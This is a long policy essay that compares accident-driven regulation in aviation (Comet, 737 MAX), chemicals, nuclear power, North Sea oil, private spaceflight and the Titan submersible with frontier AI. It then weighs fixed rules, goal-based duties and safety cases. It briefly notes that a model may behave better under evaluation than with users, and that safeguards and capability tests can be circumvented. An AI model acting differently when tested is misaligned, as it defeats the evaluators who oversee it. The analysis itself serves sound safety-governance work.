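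By 2023, American commercial airlines had fewer than 0.15 accidents per 100,000 scheduled flights, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025). This rate covers all airline accidents, so it can't be compared directly with a count of midair collisions. Safety has obviously improved over the century, but these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from regulation.

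### What the Comet crashes taught certifiers

The British Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952 and failed in a way its manufacturer thought it had tested for. In January 1954, one broke up near Elba with 35 people aboard. The airline grounded its Comets, modified them to address every cause its engineers could think of, and resumed flights in March. About two weeks later, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

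Investigators then put a whole Comet cabin in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure to imitate flights. After about 3,000 real and simulated flights, the cabin split at the corner of an opening, because repeated loading had fatigued the metal. The manufacturer, de Havilland, had run a similar test on a section of cabin, which had survived more than 16,000 cycles. But engineers had earlier loaded that section to about twice its working pressure, which happened to strengthen the metal around its weakest points and made the section tougher than the aircraft that passengers flew in.

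Certification authorities then demanded much better evidence about fatigue. American rules from 1956 required a manufacturer to prove either how long a structure would last or that the aircraft would survive if part of it cracked. Regulators could write this requirement because investigators had reproduced the failure and knew its cause.

AI developers can run into the same two problems. A model may behave better in an evaluation than it does with users, just as the strengthened cabin outlasted the ones in service. And a developer who sees a failure without understanding it may patch every cause they can think of, as the airline did between the crashes. Unlike the Comet's investigators, who had to recover wreckage from the sea, developers can rerun a model thousands of times. But rerunning a failure doesn't explain it, and without an explanation developers can't tell what else will fail in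 the same way.

### Looser rules for small aircraft, and the 737 MAX

By the 2010s, Congress and the FAA had concluded that some of the detailed rules aviation had accumulated were delaying safer equipment. The design rules for small aircraft, known as Part 23, were mostly prescriptive, meaning they stated exactly what a manufacturer must do. They assumed conventional aircraft, so a company that wanted to use something unusual, such as an electric motor, had to negotiate special conditions. A rewrite that took effect in 2017 replaced many of these rules with performance-based requirements, which state the result a design must achieve. A manufacturer can show that its design achieves that result by following an industry standard the FAA accepts, though the FAA still has to certify the design.

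Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that aviation's requirements for documentation and independent checks have helped innovation by making it clearer to companies what they could be liable for. The history of Part 23 supports a narrower claim, that requiring evidence may not hold an industry back much, although requiring a particular design can.

The FAA relaxed these rules after decades of experience with small aircraft, and it could rely on established engineering standards. An AI regulator that began with broad requirements would have to judge each developer's evidence with much less experience and fewer established standards. It would therefore need strong technical staff, though not necessarily decades of prescriptive rules first.

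The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator relies too heavily on a company's account of its own product. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the certification work. Boeing added software to the MAX that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but key FAA staff didn't fully understand the change. The company also left the software out of the pilots' manual, assuming crews would treat a malfunction as a familiar fault and react quickly. Bad sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

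After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a correction. In 2020, Congress tightened the FAA's control over the certification work it delegates to manufacturers.

The Boeing 737 MAX failure came at the point where outside oversight was weakest, so it is a better argument for independent oversight than against having any, though a critic of the aviation model could cite it as evidence that the model's paperwork achieves little. It should still worry AI regulators, because the same weakness would be normal practice in AI. Kierans and colleagues describe frontier AI developers as opaque about their testing and governance, and say that checking their safety claims falls largely to the companies themselves or to evaluators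 they have hired.

### Chemicals, nuclear power and North Sea oil

Disasters pushed several other industries into stricter regimes, but the new regimes differed a great deal.

In July 1976, a reactor at a chemical plant near Seveso in northern Italy overheated and released a cloud containing dioxin. Nobody died immediately, but about 200 people, many of them children, developed a disfiguring skin disease. Families had to leave their homes, and the authorities slaughtered tens of thousands of animals. In 1982, a European directive required operators of the most hazardous plants to identify how a major accident could happen, show the authorities how they would prevent it, and plan for emergencies. The directive addressed the risk all these plants shared, that an accident could spread beyond the site. It didn't prescribe how to run each chemical process, because that would have been impossible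 across so many kinds of plant.

The American nuclear power industry began with more oversight than the chemical industry did. Private companies needed federal licences for their reactors from the 1950s, when the industry had hardly any operating experience, because people knew that reactors could do great harm. This is an exception to the idea that strict institutions develop only after a technology is safe.

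Licensing didn't prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency supply. About half the reactor core melted, but the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made a similar mistake. Their reactor was running at low power, so they recovered in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island.

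Before the end of 1979, the nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects each plant by sending experienced people from other plants. It reports the results privately, so staff can be franker with it than with a regulator. It has some leverage, because its ratings affect the price of insurance and because the federal regulator can shut a plant down.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, ask what AI companies can learn from industry-led safety efforts like this one. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and use them to develop five recommendations for AI industry bodies, such as the Frontier Model Forum, and two for national regulators. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in governing frontier AI because they use the companies' own expertise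 and resources.

This seems right, since AI companies know things about their models that no government does. But Simpson and colleagues chose two industries in which industry bodies had been key to improving safety. Such cases can show that voluntary bodies sometimes work, but not how often they fail. The nuclear companies could also cooperate unusually easily, because most were local monopolies in 1979 and could share safety lessons without losing customers. AI developers compete directly, and sharing a safety lesson may also reveal how a company built its model.

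Nuclear regulation also does not guarantee that people will acknowledge bad news. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where people could follow formal procedures and still overlook uncomfortable facts.

North Sea oil regulation became stricter in a different way. On the Piper Alpha platform in July 1988, the night shift restarted a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped, and the explosions and fire killed 167 people. Government inspectors had visited the month before but missed the weaknesses that mattered. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended moving safety regulation away from the energy department, which also promoted oil production. It also recommended replacing many detailed rules with goals and requiring every operator to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by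 evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The government accepted all the recommendations.

After that, operators had to identify the main hazards on each platform and convince the regulator that they had controlled them. Showing that they had followed a list of rules was no longer enough. They could choose their methods more freely but had less say in whether the result was good enough. Britain has not had another platform disaster on this scale, but such disasters are so rare that the new regime may not be the reason.

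On the North Sea, the government made oversight much stricter while making the rules less detailed. The FAA similarly made Part 23 less detailed but kept its power to refuse a certificate.

### Private spaceflight and the Titan

Since 2004, American law has barred the FAA from writing most rules to protect people aboard commercial spacecraft. Supporters call this the learning period because it gives companies time to develop before regulation could hold them back. Congress first set it to expire in 2012 and has extended it several times, most recently in December 2024. The FAA's *Human Space Flight* gives the current expiry date as 1 January 2028.

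Companies must still follow some safety rules during the learning period. The FAA licenses launches to protect people on the ground and other users of the airspace. A company must successfully test its vehicle in flight before it can carry passengers, and must tell them in writing that the government hasn't certified the vehicle as safe. The FAA may also write passenger-safety rules in response to a death, a serious injury or a dangerous near miss. It chose not to after a Virgin Galactic vehicle broke up on a test flight in 2014, killing one of the crew. The accident investigators hadn't recommended any such rules.

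According to the Congressional Research Service, that was the only catastrophic failure in 36 commercial suborbital flights with people aboard by May 2025, and there had been none in 15 orbital flights. One failure in 36 is a rate of about 2.8%, but with so few flights the true rate could plausibly be from under 0.1% to about 14%. This is too little evidence to call the industry either safe or dangerous.

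The learning has also been slow. The Government Accountability Office counted only six commercial operations with people aboard from 2018 to 2020, and 32 over the next three years. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, reviewed the industry for the FAA in 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* reports that RAND found some progress on voluntary standards but a consensus that much remained to be done, and that it advised letting the learning period expire. The FAA agreed that the industry was ready, while major industry groups wanted more time. RAND also warned that companies may not share their mishaps for fear of helping competitors. A moratorium with a fixed end date can therefore expire or be extended again without the industry having learned much. One that ended after a set number of flights, and required companies to share what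 went wrong, would at least be tied to learning.

*Learning Period and Informed Consent*, a statement by the advocacy group Alliance for Space Development, says that the policy copies the early unregulated years of commercial aviation. It says that industry standards emerged on their own, and that government later banned only practices that had already proved unsafe. The group is right that the industry itself asked for regulation, but the 1926 rules required licences for every pilot and aircraft in interstate commerce, including those that had never had an accident.

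There is also evidence that outside standards don't have to stop a young space industry. NASA buys flights for its astronauts from private companies and requires designs with an estimated risk of losing the crew no higher than 1 in 270. SpaceX has carried astronauts under this programme. However, a company without a customer like NASA might have found the same standard too expensive.

The strongest reason for the learning period is that passengers know the risk and choose to take it, but most victims of AI misuse would not have made that choice. An AI policy that followed the space model closely would let users accept risks to themselves but regulate risks to everyone else from the start.

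The *Titan* submersible had no legal exemption like the one for spacecraft, but it operated without outside approval. Its owner, OceanGate, was an American company that took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. The submersible imploded on a dive in June 2023, killing all five people aboard, including OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush.

Deep-diving submersibles usually have spherical hulls of steel or titanium, while the *Titan*'s was mainly a carbon-fibre cylinder. *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), a report by the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how OceanGate tested it. A stress analysis for the second version of the hull predicted the cylinder would survive to about 7,500 metres. A one-third scale model then imploded at 2,800 metres, and OceanGate stopped a test of another at 2,500 metres because it was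 about to fail. The company changed its manufacturing method, built the full-size hull and pressure-tested it to 4,200 metres, a little deeper than the wreck of the *Titanic*.

The *Titan* then reached the *Titanic* 13 times in 2021 and 2022. People heard a loud bang as it came up from one of those dives, and some of the hull sensors gave different readings on later dives. The NTSB concluded that the hull was probably damaged by then and that the company should have taken it out of service at once. OceanGate misread the data and kept diving. Its earlier successes did not show that the hull was still safe, because each dive may have weakened it. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Submersible Implosion and Loss of Life* (2026) found that OceanGate had never checked whether the finished cylinder was as strong as its design assumed. The company also relied on an acoustic alarm without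 having shown that it would sound early enough.

An outside reviewer might well have caught these problems. Shipowners can ask a classification society, a private body that sets engineering standards, to review a vessel's design and inspect it during and after construction. OceanGate gave up on this in 2018. A former engineering director told investigators that Rush thought it would take too long. In a blog post the following year, the company complained of multi-year approval cycles and called outside review of every innovation "an anathema to rapid innovation". It also argued that classification does too little to check how a company operates its vessel. That may be true, but it justifies adding a check on operations rather than skipping the check on the hull.

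In its own findings, published in August 2025, the US Coast Guard said that OceanGate had created and exploited confusion among regulators (Associated Press, *Titan sub disaster was caused by weak safety and oversight, Coast Guard says*, 2025). The company called its passengers "mission specialists" to get around the rules for small passenger vessels. Staff who raised safety concerns risked losing their jobs. According to the NTSB, an engineering director refused to approve an expedition in 2019 after a crack appeared in the first hull, and was no longer at the company shortly afterwards.

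Canada's transport department also missed its chance to inspect the *Titan*. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that the department knew the submersible was sailing from St John's but treated it as cargo on a Canadian ship. The Bahamas insisted on classification when OceanGate tried to register there, and the company dropped the application. International guidelines for passenger submersibles existed, but they were binding only in countries that wrote them into law.

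In 2018, dozens of people in the industry signed a letter warning Rush that OceanGate's approach could end in catastrophe and damage the whole industry. Their professional society never formally sent it, but Rush received it anyway. His peers had no power to stop him, which is the weakness of relying on voluntary bodies alone.

The *Titan* is limited evidence about AI because submersible engineering already had mature standards, and no AI regulator could yet give a developer an equally mature set. The NTSB lists nine other crewed submersibles able to reach 4,000 metres, all of them under a classification society or a military standard, so OceanGate avoided a check that its peers accepted. The case still shows what a company under financial pressure may do when outside review is optional. It also suggests that regulators should offer a workable route to approval for unusual designs. The Coast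 Guard seems to agree, since gCaptain's *Titan Tragedy Spurs Sweeping Safety Overhaul* reports that it recommended a clearer path to certification for novel submersibles as well as binding international rules.

### How the cases compare with frontier AI

The ratings below are rough judgements. They describe each industry around the time of the events above.

| Case | Understanding of failure | Containment of early accidents | Accidents to learn from | Outside oversight |
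|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation, 1926 | Partial, but wreckage gave clues | Mostly people aboard | Frequent | Federal licences and certificates |
| Comet, 1954 | Poor until the tank test | Mostly people aboard | Few, but closely alike | Government certification |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Good after investigation | Mostly people aboard | Very rare | Strong on paper, partly delegated |
| Chemicals, 1976 | Good for many processes, with gaps | Could reach neighbours | Occasional | Uneven before the 1982 directive |
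| US nuclear power, 1979 | Good on physics, weaker on operators | Strong at Three Mile Island | Very rare, with more near misses | Federal licences, then peer inspection too |
| North Sea oil, 1988 | Good, but badly applied | Mostly workers on the platform | Occasional | Weak inspections, then safety cases |
| Private spaceflight | Growing, from few flights | Mostly people aboard | Very rare | Strong for the public, limited for passengers |
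| *Titan*, 2023 | Poor for its new hull | People aboard | Very rare, with clear warnings | None in practice |
| Frontier AI | Often poor | Weak, because models can be copied and act online | Many minor failures, few severe ones | Uneven, and reliant on developers' information |

Frontier AI differs from these industries most in how hard its accidents could be to contain. In most of these cases, an early accident killed passengers, crew or workers, and the industry could learn from it before anything worse happened. Chemicals and nuclear power are closer to AI because their accidents could harm people outside the plant. But a plant, unlike a stolen copy of a model, stays in one place where inspectors can visit it.

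These histories can't prove which rules would work for AI. Most of the cases became famous because something went badly wrong. Early regulation probably also killed off some promising technologies, but those left no accidents to study, and few historians have written about them. Nor can we know how many people would have died in American aviation without the 1926 Act. The cases are more useful for disproving sweeping claims. For example, American airlines asked for federal licensing and then flourished, which counts against the claim that early licensing always stifles a young industry.

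## Arguments for fixed rules now and for flexible duties first

Early American aviation shows that a government can license a young industry without stifling it, but it doesn't show how to word the requirements. A government can write prescriptive rules, as the FAA once did for small aircraft, or goal-based duties, which state a result and leave the developer to choose and justify the means of reaching it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares the choice to traffic law, where a government can limit drivers to 70 miles per hour or tell them to drive at a reasonable speed.

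Supporters of flexible duties fear that early rules will lock AI developers into poor methods. Supporters of fixed rules fear that developers will use flexibility to cut corners and cause harm, some of it permanent. A government can respond to both fears by limiting the risk without prescribing the method, as Britain did on the North Sea.

### How a rule freezes practice

Suppose a regulator requires every developer to test its models with one set of questions, the best test available at the time. Developers hire staff and build software to run it, and other companies sell help with it. Two years later, a researcher invents a much better test. A developer that adopts the new test must still run the old one and gets no credit for doing more, so the better test is only an extra expense. The regulator could revise the rule, but first it has to notice the problem, consult the industry and overcome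 the objections of everyone who has paid to comply with the old version. Until then, any developer that passes the old test can say it has done everything the law requires.

Nobody in this example has to act in bad faith, but companies that do can also game a precise rule because they know exactly what it requires. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars ran software that cut their emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road.

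In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early proposal, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) called for government safety standards and raised the possibility of licensing developers. They warned against both overregulation that holds back innovation and moving too slowly to keep pace with AI, and they wanted a standard-setting process that allowed quick revision. This is hard to arrange because legislation usually takes the longest to update, according to Schuett and colleagues, and voluntary standards can be slow too, since many parties have to agree on each change.

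Flexible duties can also turn into fixed, detailed rules without any legislator having voted for the details. In the EU, a company that follows certain official standards gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities presume it has met the legal duty behind the standard. This helps companies know whether they comply, but it also gives them a reason to do no more than the standard describes.

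The argument that fixed rules would freeze current practice is strongest for methods that are still changing, such as tests of what a model can do. It is weak against rules that require developers to keep records or report serious accidents within a few days, since a better test wouldn't make either rule obsolete.

### Which requirements should be specific?

Schuett and colleagues start with four factors when deciding whether a requirement should be a specific rule or a general duty. A specific rule makes more sense when people understand the risk and know what behaviour would reduce it, or when companies badly need legal certainty. It also makes more sense when companies' interests conflict with the public's, because a company that wants to do as little as possible will read a general duty in its own favour.

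They then ask whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should fill in the details. The job should go to whoever has the expertise, can update the requirement quickly and has interests close to the public's. A higher body should delegate the job only if it can monitor the result.

Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023. The table shows their conclusions on six.

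| Practice | How specific for now | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety frameworks | General | The risks change quickly, and experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | General | The science is young, and the best method varies between models |
| Reporting information to governments and others | Quite specific | It is fairly clear what governments need, and companies have reasons to withhold it |
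| Security, including protection of model weights | In between | Much depends on technical details, but national security experts already know a lot |
| Channels for outsiders to report weaknesses | Specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws in the model | Software companies have good practices to copy, but developers often don't know how to fix a model's flaws |
| Marking AI-generated material | Rather specific | Other fields have standards that AI developers could adapt |

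The last verdict is the least convincing. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks, the hidden signals that identify AI-generated material, don't reliably survive tampering. If nobody yet knows how to make a practice work, their own second question counts against setting detailed rules for it.

They are more cautious about prescribing how to run evaluations than about requiring them. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that leading AI companies should test their models for dangerous capabilities. The method is hard to prescribe partly because of elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability, for instance by giving it tools or training it further. The best techniques can differ a lot between models, and the developer's staff usually know the most about them.

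Schuett and colleagues advise governments to start mostly with general principles, have regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. They expect the requirements to become more specific over time. American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from specific rules to a more goal-based approach beginning in the 1990s, because the rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and critics in the industry still found them too burdensome. But nuclear regulators at first knew more than the industry, because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators know less than the companies, so they are less equipped to write detailed rules.

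This is a good reason not to begin with detailed rules on testing, but it also shows the plan's weak point. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' interests conflict with the public's, which by their own reasoning calls for either specific rules or close oversight. They choose oversight, but they also assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, which makes close oversight difficult. If a government passed a general duty but never hired the experts to enforce it, companies would be left regulating themselves and could now claim to be complying with the law. Schuett and colleagues accept that relying more on rules might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

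### How a safety case works

A safety case can make a flexible duty more demanding. The developer has to argue that its system is safe enough, and the reviewer assumes otherwise until the argument is convincing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope.

They illustrate this with a sketch. The objective is for the system to have less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument breaks this into smaller claims, for example that experts have identified the capabilities a model would need to cause such a disaster and that this model lacks them. The evidence includes test results and a report from outsiders who have attacked the model to find its weaknesses. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds, such as people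 being able to use the model only through the company's own service, where the company monitors them. It also allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt and equip the model. Once progress exceeds that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

In 2024 the easiest safety argument was that a model wasn't capable enough to do serious harm. Buhl and colleagues expected this argument to stop working as models improved. A developer would then have to argue that its safeguards could contain a dangerous model, that the model reliably wouldn't use its abilities to cause harm, or that other AI systems had checked it. They wrote that nobody had well-established methods for supporting these arguments, and developers would need those methods just as mistakes became more harmful.

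Even so, Buhl and colleagues prefer safety cases to precise rules for deciding whether a frontier system is safe enough to deploy. Experts have little confidence about which precise actions would make these systems safe, developers know more than regulators, and rules are hard to change once they are in force. The few companies at the frontier also have the resources for the extra work that safety cases require.

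Safety cases have several drawbacks. They are long technical arguments that may be partly secret, so outsiders can check them less easily than a short public rule. Reviewers must also use their own judgement, so they may be inconsistent. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases make industries safer, although most practitioners think they work and Britain has required them offshore since the Piper Alpha disaster.

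Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could use safety cases at the frontier, learn from them which safeguards work, and then write precise rules for later systems of similar capability. A small company releasing a model that would have been advanced three years earlier could then follow a list, which is much cheaper than writing a safety case. This is sensible, because safety practices are likely to settle first for systems behind the frontier. But a model's danger also depends on its surroundings. A model that was harmless three years ago may become dangerous once somebody connects it to new tools, so these rules would need regular review too.

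*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects to turning safety cases into rules. It is criticising a similar proposal by other researchers, but the objection also applies here. The paper argues that a safety case should change along with the system and its setting, and that turning it into a fixed standard removes the flexibility that justified using it. This seems too strict. If several safety cases show that a safeguard works, a regulator can require that safeguard elsewhere and still ask for safety cases where the risks are new.

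Feakins and colleagues write from the field of safety assurance, which developed safety cases for industries such as nuclear power. Their main criticism is that AI researchers have borrowed the name while leaving out much of the method. Like Leveson, they want safety work to begin with the design. Engineers in those industries start the safety case at that stage, so the hazards they identify can change what they build, whereas AI researchers have mostly discussed arguments that a developer makes once the model is finished. A developer who started earlier might change the training data so that a model learned less about weapons, and would record why. A case written only at the end can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise in approving what the company already meant to do.

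Buhl and colleagues are less open to this criticism than some, since they say developers should build the safety case during development and keep updating it after release. Still, their main example is a deployment decision. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal to require safety cases before frontier training runs continue would have developers make the argument earlier, while they can still change the model. But pausing a training run is expensive, so the company would be under pressure to accept its own argument, and someone outside the company would need to judge it.

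### One requirement written three ways

Suppose a government wants developers to find out whether their models could help untrained people make biological weapons. It could write the requirement in any of these ways, all invented for this example.

| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | Before release, the developer must run the 500 questions in Test B. It must not release a model that answers more than 60% of them correctly. |
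| Goal-based duty | The developer must take adequate steps to find out whether the model gives untrained people significant help in making biological weapons. It must not release the model unless the risk is acceptably low. |
| Safety case | The developer must submit an argument, with evidence, that releasing the model in a stated way keeps this risk below the regulator's limit. It must not release the model until the regulator accepts the argument. |

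The prescriptive rule is the easiest to enforce, because any inspector can check a score. But a dangerous model might pass with 58% because its developer made little effort to bring out its full ability. Or it might know few facts but be good at helping someone work out why an experiment failed, which the questions don't measure. A harmless model might fail with 65% because it has learned what is in ordinary textbooks. Both kinds of error are likely to become more common as models and their uses change.

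On paper, the goal-based duty covers all these situations, but the developer gets the first say on what counts as "adequate" and "significant". One company might spend months on a trial that measures how much the model helps volunteers with harmless laboratory tasks. Another might spend an afternoon asking the model questions, and both would claim to have complied. The regulator could challenge the second company, but it would have to show that an afternoon wasn't enough, perhaps after the harm had already happened. Until it did, the more careful company would be spending more money and losing time to its competitor.

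A safety case would force the second company to explain why an afternoon of questions was enough. But its conclusion can be false even if every claim in it is true. For example, the developer might show that the model can't guide an untrained person through the hardest steps, without considering someone with a little training who uses two models together. The argument might also be sound on the day of release and fail a few months later, when users find a way around the safeguards. And if the regulator has three weeks and a small staff to review 400 pages, it may approve a bad argument because it looks thorough.

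Because the three forms have different weaknesses, a government could combine them. It could set a minimum test by rule, require developers to do any further testing that current knowledge suggests, and ask for a safety case before the release of the most capable models. The minimum test would catch the laziest developers, provided the regulator never treated a pass as proof of safety.

### The case for strict limits now

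Starting with flexible duties makes sense if people can learn from their mistakes. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that AI may not allow this. The paper gives their own views, though it appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They point out that people drove mass-produced cars for more than 50 years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt. Many died as a result, but the harm from car crashes was limited, and Collman and colleagues see no such limit for frontier AI.

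A review of the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dating from December 2023 to March 2025, found that none gave a way to estimate the probability of a disaster. The companies mostly listed the dangers they could foresee and planned for those. Anthropic, for example, recognised the potential danger of highly persuasive models but left it out of its commitments because nobody understood it well enough. Nuclear operators, by contrast, have to understand their plants deeply and have so many backups that a plant can often survive several unprecedented failures. NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of a catastrophe and the thresholds at which it would stop.

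The comparison is brief, and some of the companies have since rewritten their frameworks. Collman and colleagues also concede that good risk management usually takes a new industry decades of trial and error. But their criticism identifies a real problem with goal-based duties, because a duty to keep risk "acceptably low" means little until somebody says how low that is. They would accept even a rough guess, since a 20% chance of disaster calls for a different decision from a 0.2% chance. They want the numbers published partly because critics can dispute a number more easily than a vague assurance, although a company could still publish a comforting number that nobody can verify.

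They also think companies avoid such estimates because an honest one would put off investors and alarm politicians. They admit they can only guess at motives, but the conflict of interest exists whatever the motives are. A company that releases a model early keeps the revenue, while much of the harm from serious misuse would fall on people who never used the product. A company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. A fixed rule that binds all developers at once removes that disadvantage of waiting, while a general duty does so only if the regulator holds every company to the same standard.

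Loose duties can also entrench bad habits. If a regulator accepts a weak safety case from the first company that submits one, others will copy it, and the regulator will find it awkward to reject theirs. By then, companies will have planned products and budgets around the weak standard, and they will resist a stricter one as firmly as they would resist changes to an outdated rule. The freezing argument is therefore a reason to be careful about whichever approach comes first, including a flexible duty.

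Voluntary promises are weaker still. Collman and colleagues report that Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training, and later removed that promise from its policy.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has long argued that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they release it, as nuclear operators must before they start a reactor. This strict requirement fixes the result and puts the burden of proof on developers, but leaves them free to find better methods. It therefore isn't prescriptive in the sense that worries Schuett and colleagues, and the freezing argument hardly applies to it.

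A better objection is that the proof may be impossible to provide, which would make the requirement a ban. Supporters can reply that a company shouldn't release a model if it can't show that the model won't cause a catastrophe. That is persuasive for models that might help kill thousands of people, but much less so for ordinary products, where demanding the same level of proof would block many useful ones to avoid small and reversible harms.

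*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects the view of AI behind these arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and want governments to prioritise resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. This could include detecting outbreaks sooner to limit the harm from biological weapons and making software more secure against cyberattacks. Unlike rules for developers, such defences still help when an attacker uses a model from a company that ignored the rules.

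Resilience is worth having whichever side is right about AI. But it takes years to build, AI developers don't usually pay for it, and it can't help with a disaster too large to recover from. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such disasters speculative and worry that strict controls would concentrate AI in a few companies. They therefore disagree with Russell and MIRI mostly about how likely an unrecoverable disaster is, and whether smaller accidents would give enough warning of it. Someone who expects plenty of warning can reasonably prefer to wait for better rules.

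### What delay costs

The choice between acting now and waiting for better knowledge can be written as a sum. A government should act now if:

expected harm during the delay > chance that the rule is wrong × cost of undoing it

The left side is only the harm that acting now would prevent, while the right side includes the money companies wasted on complying and the better methods they neglected.

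The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a serious AI accident has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost $20 billion, so the expected harm is $400 million a year. A prescriptive rule would prevent half of that harm, worth $200 million a year. But the rule has a 30% chance of being wrong and would cost $1 billion to undo, so the expected cost of a mistake is $300 million. A goal-based duty would prevent only a quarter of the harm, worth $100 million a year, because some developers would interpret it loosely. It has a 10% chance of being wrong and would cost $500 million to undo, so the expected cost of a mistake is $50 million.

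| Time until better knowledge arrives | Net benefit of the prescriptive rule | Net benefit of the goal-based duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −$100 million | +$50 million |
| 2 years | +$100 million | +$150 million |
| 3 years | +$300 million | +$250 million |

If better knowledge is a year away, this rule does more harm than good, but the duty is already worth having. After two and a half years, the rule has done more good than the duty, because it prevents more harm each year and a mistake is a one-time loss. The case for flexible duties first therefore depends on how soon people will know enough to write good rules. If a government keeps expecting to know enough in another year or two, it may wait much longer than it would have chosen to.

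The example leaves out that the cost of undoing a rule grows as companies build on it, so a rule that would be cheap to repeal after a year may be very expensive to repeal after five. The omission makes the prescriptive rule look better in the bottom row than it probably is.

Irreversible harm makes the calculation harder still, partly because the result depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose a global disaster would cost $100 trillion, another invented figure. If acting now would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of it each year, it would save an expected $10 billion a year, and the possible $300 million mistake would hardly matter. If it would remove only a 1 in a million chance, it would save $100 million a year, and adopting the rule now rather than one or two years later would not be worth it. There is no good way to tell which probability is closer to the truth for an event that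 has never happened.

The sum also puts two very different mistakes on the same scale. A government can repeal a bad rule, at a cost, and do better next time, but a disaster that kills most of the population can't be undone, and there may be nobody left to learn from it. It isn't clear that any amount of money can represent such a loss. These are good reasons to give prevention more weight than the expected values alone would suggest.

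This reasoning, though, would justify almost any restriction if followed without limit, because someone can always imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh the drawbacks. Restrictions can also do permanent harm, for example if people die because a useful medicine arrives late. A reasonable safeguard is to ask those who want a strict limit to explain how the disaster could happen and why a model might contribute to it. Collman and colleagues would object, since they criticise Meta for considering only disasters whose causes it can trace. They are right that the worst danger may be one nobody has thought of, but a regulator can't set a specific limit on a danger nobody can describe. It can prepare for such a danger in more general ways, such as by requiring developers to release models gradually and keep the ability to withdraw them.

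### Rules that expire

Governments can reduce the harm from mistaken rules by making rules easier to replace, and aviation has a technique for this. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* describes the standard for software tools that help to certify aircraft. If a company starts using an approved tool in a different setting, it has to show that the new setting is equivalent to the old one or get the tool approved again. The burden of proving that the approval still holds is therefore on the company rather than the regulator.

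The same paper explains why aviation's documentation requirements suit the documents that govern an AI system, such as a company's standing instructions to it, but not the system itself. Engineers can trace each part of ordinary aircraft software back to a written requirement and forward to a test. They can't do this with a trained model, because its behaviour comes from training rather than from code someone wrote line by line. A good governing document would state what the system should achieve, how someone will check this, and what changes would make the document outdated.

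The paper's author used AI models to score 34 such documents, and none specified when it would need review. This finding is suggestive, but the author also designed the scoring scheme, and the paper acknowledges that finding a gap with the scheme doesn't validate it. The share of documents below the pass mark also rose from 37% to 94% when the author added two criteria and raised the mark to match. The paper accepts that a complete document can't make a model follow it, and the document's main practical value is telling people when to check again.

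Legislators could apply the same idea to AI rules. A rule that requires a particular biological test might lapse after two years, or as soon as most new models get nearly full marks, unless the regulator can show that the test still measures something useful. Companies that had invested in the test would then have to argue for keeping it, whereas under a permanent rule everyone else has to argue for replacing it. The underlying duty not to release a model that gives people serious help with biological weapons should have no expiry date, because a slow regulator could let the test rule lapse without replacing it.

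## Whether AI safety can be measured well enough to certify

A rule against releasing dangerous models works only if somebody can tell which models are dangerous. Aviation regulators handle the equivalent problem by certifying an aircraft's design against a published standard. An airline can then buy many aircraft of that design without repeating the check.

Certification needs a standard for what is safe enough, a test that shows whether a product meets it, and a product that stays the same after the test. Airliners meet these conditions fairly well. Frontier AI models don't fully meet any of them, but some of the work surrounding the models does.

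### Where aviation's one in a billion comes from

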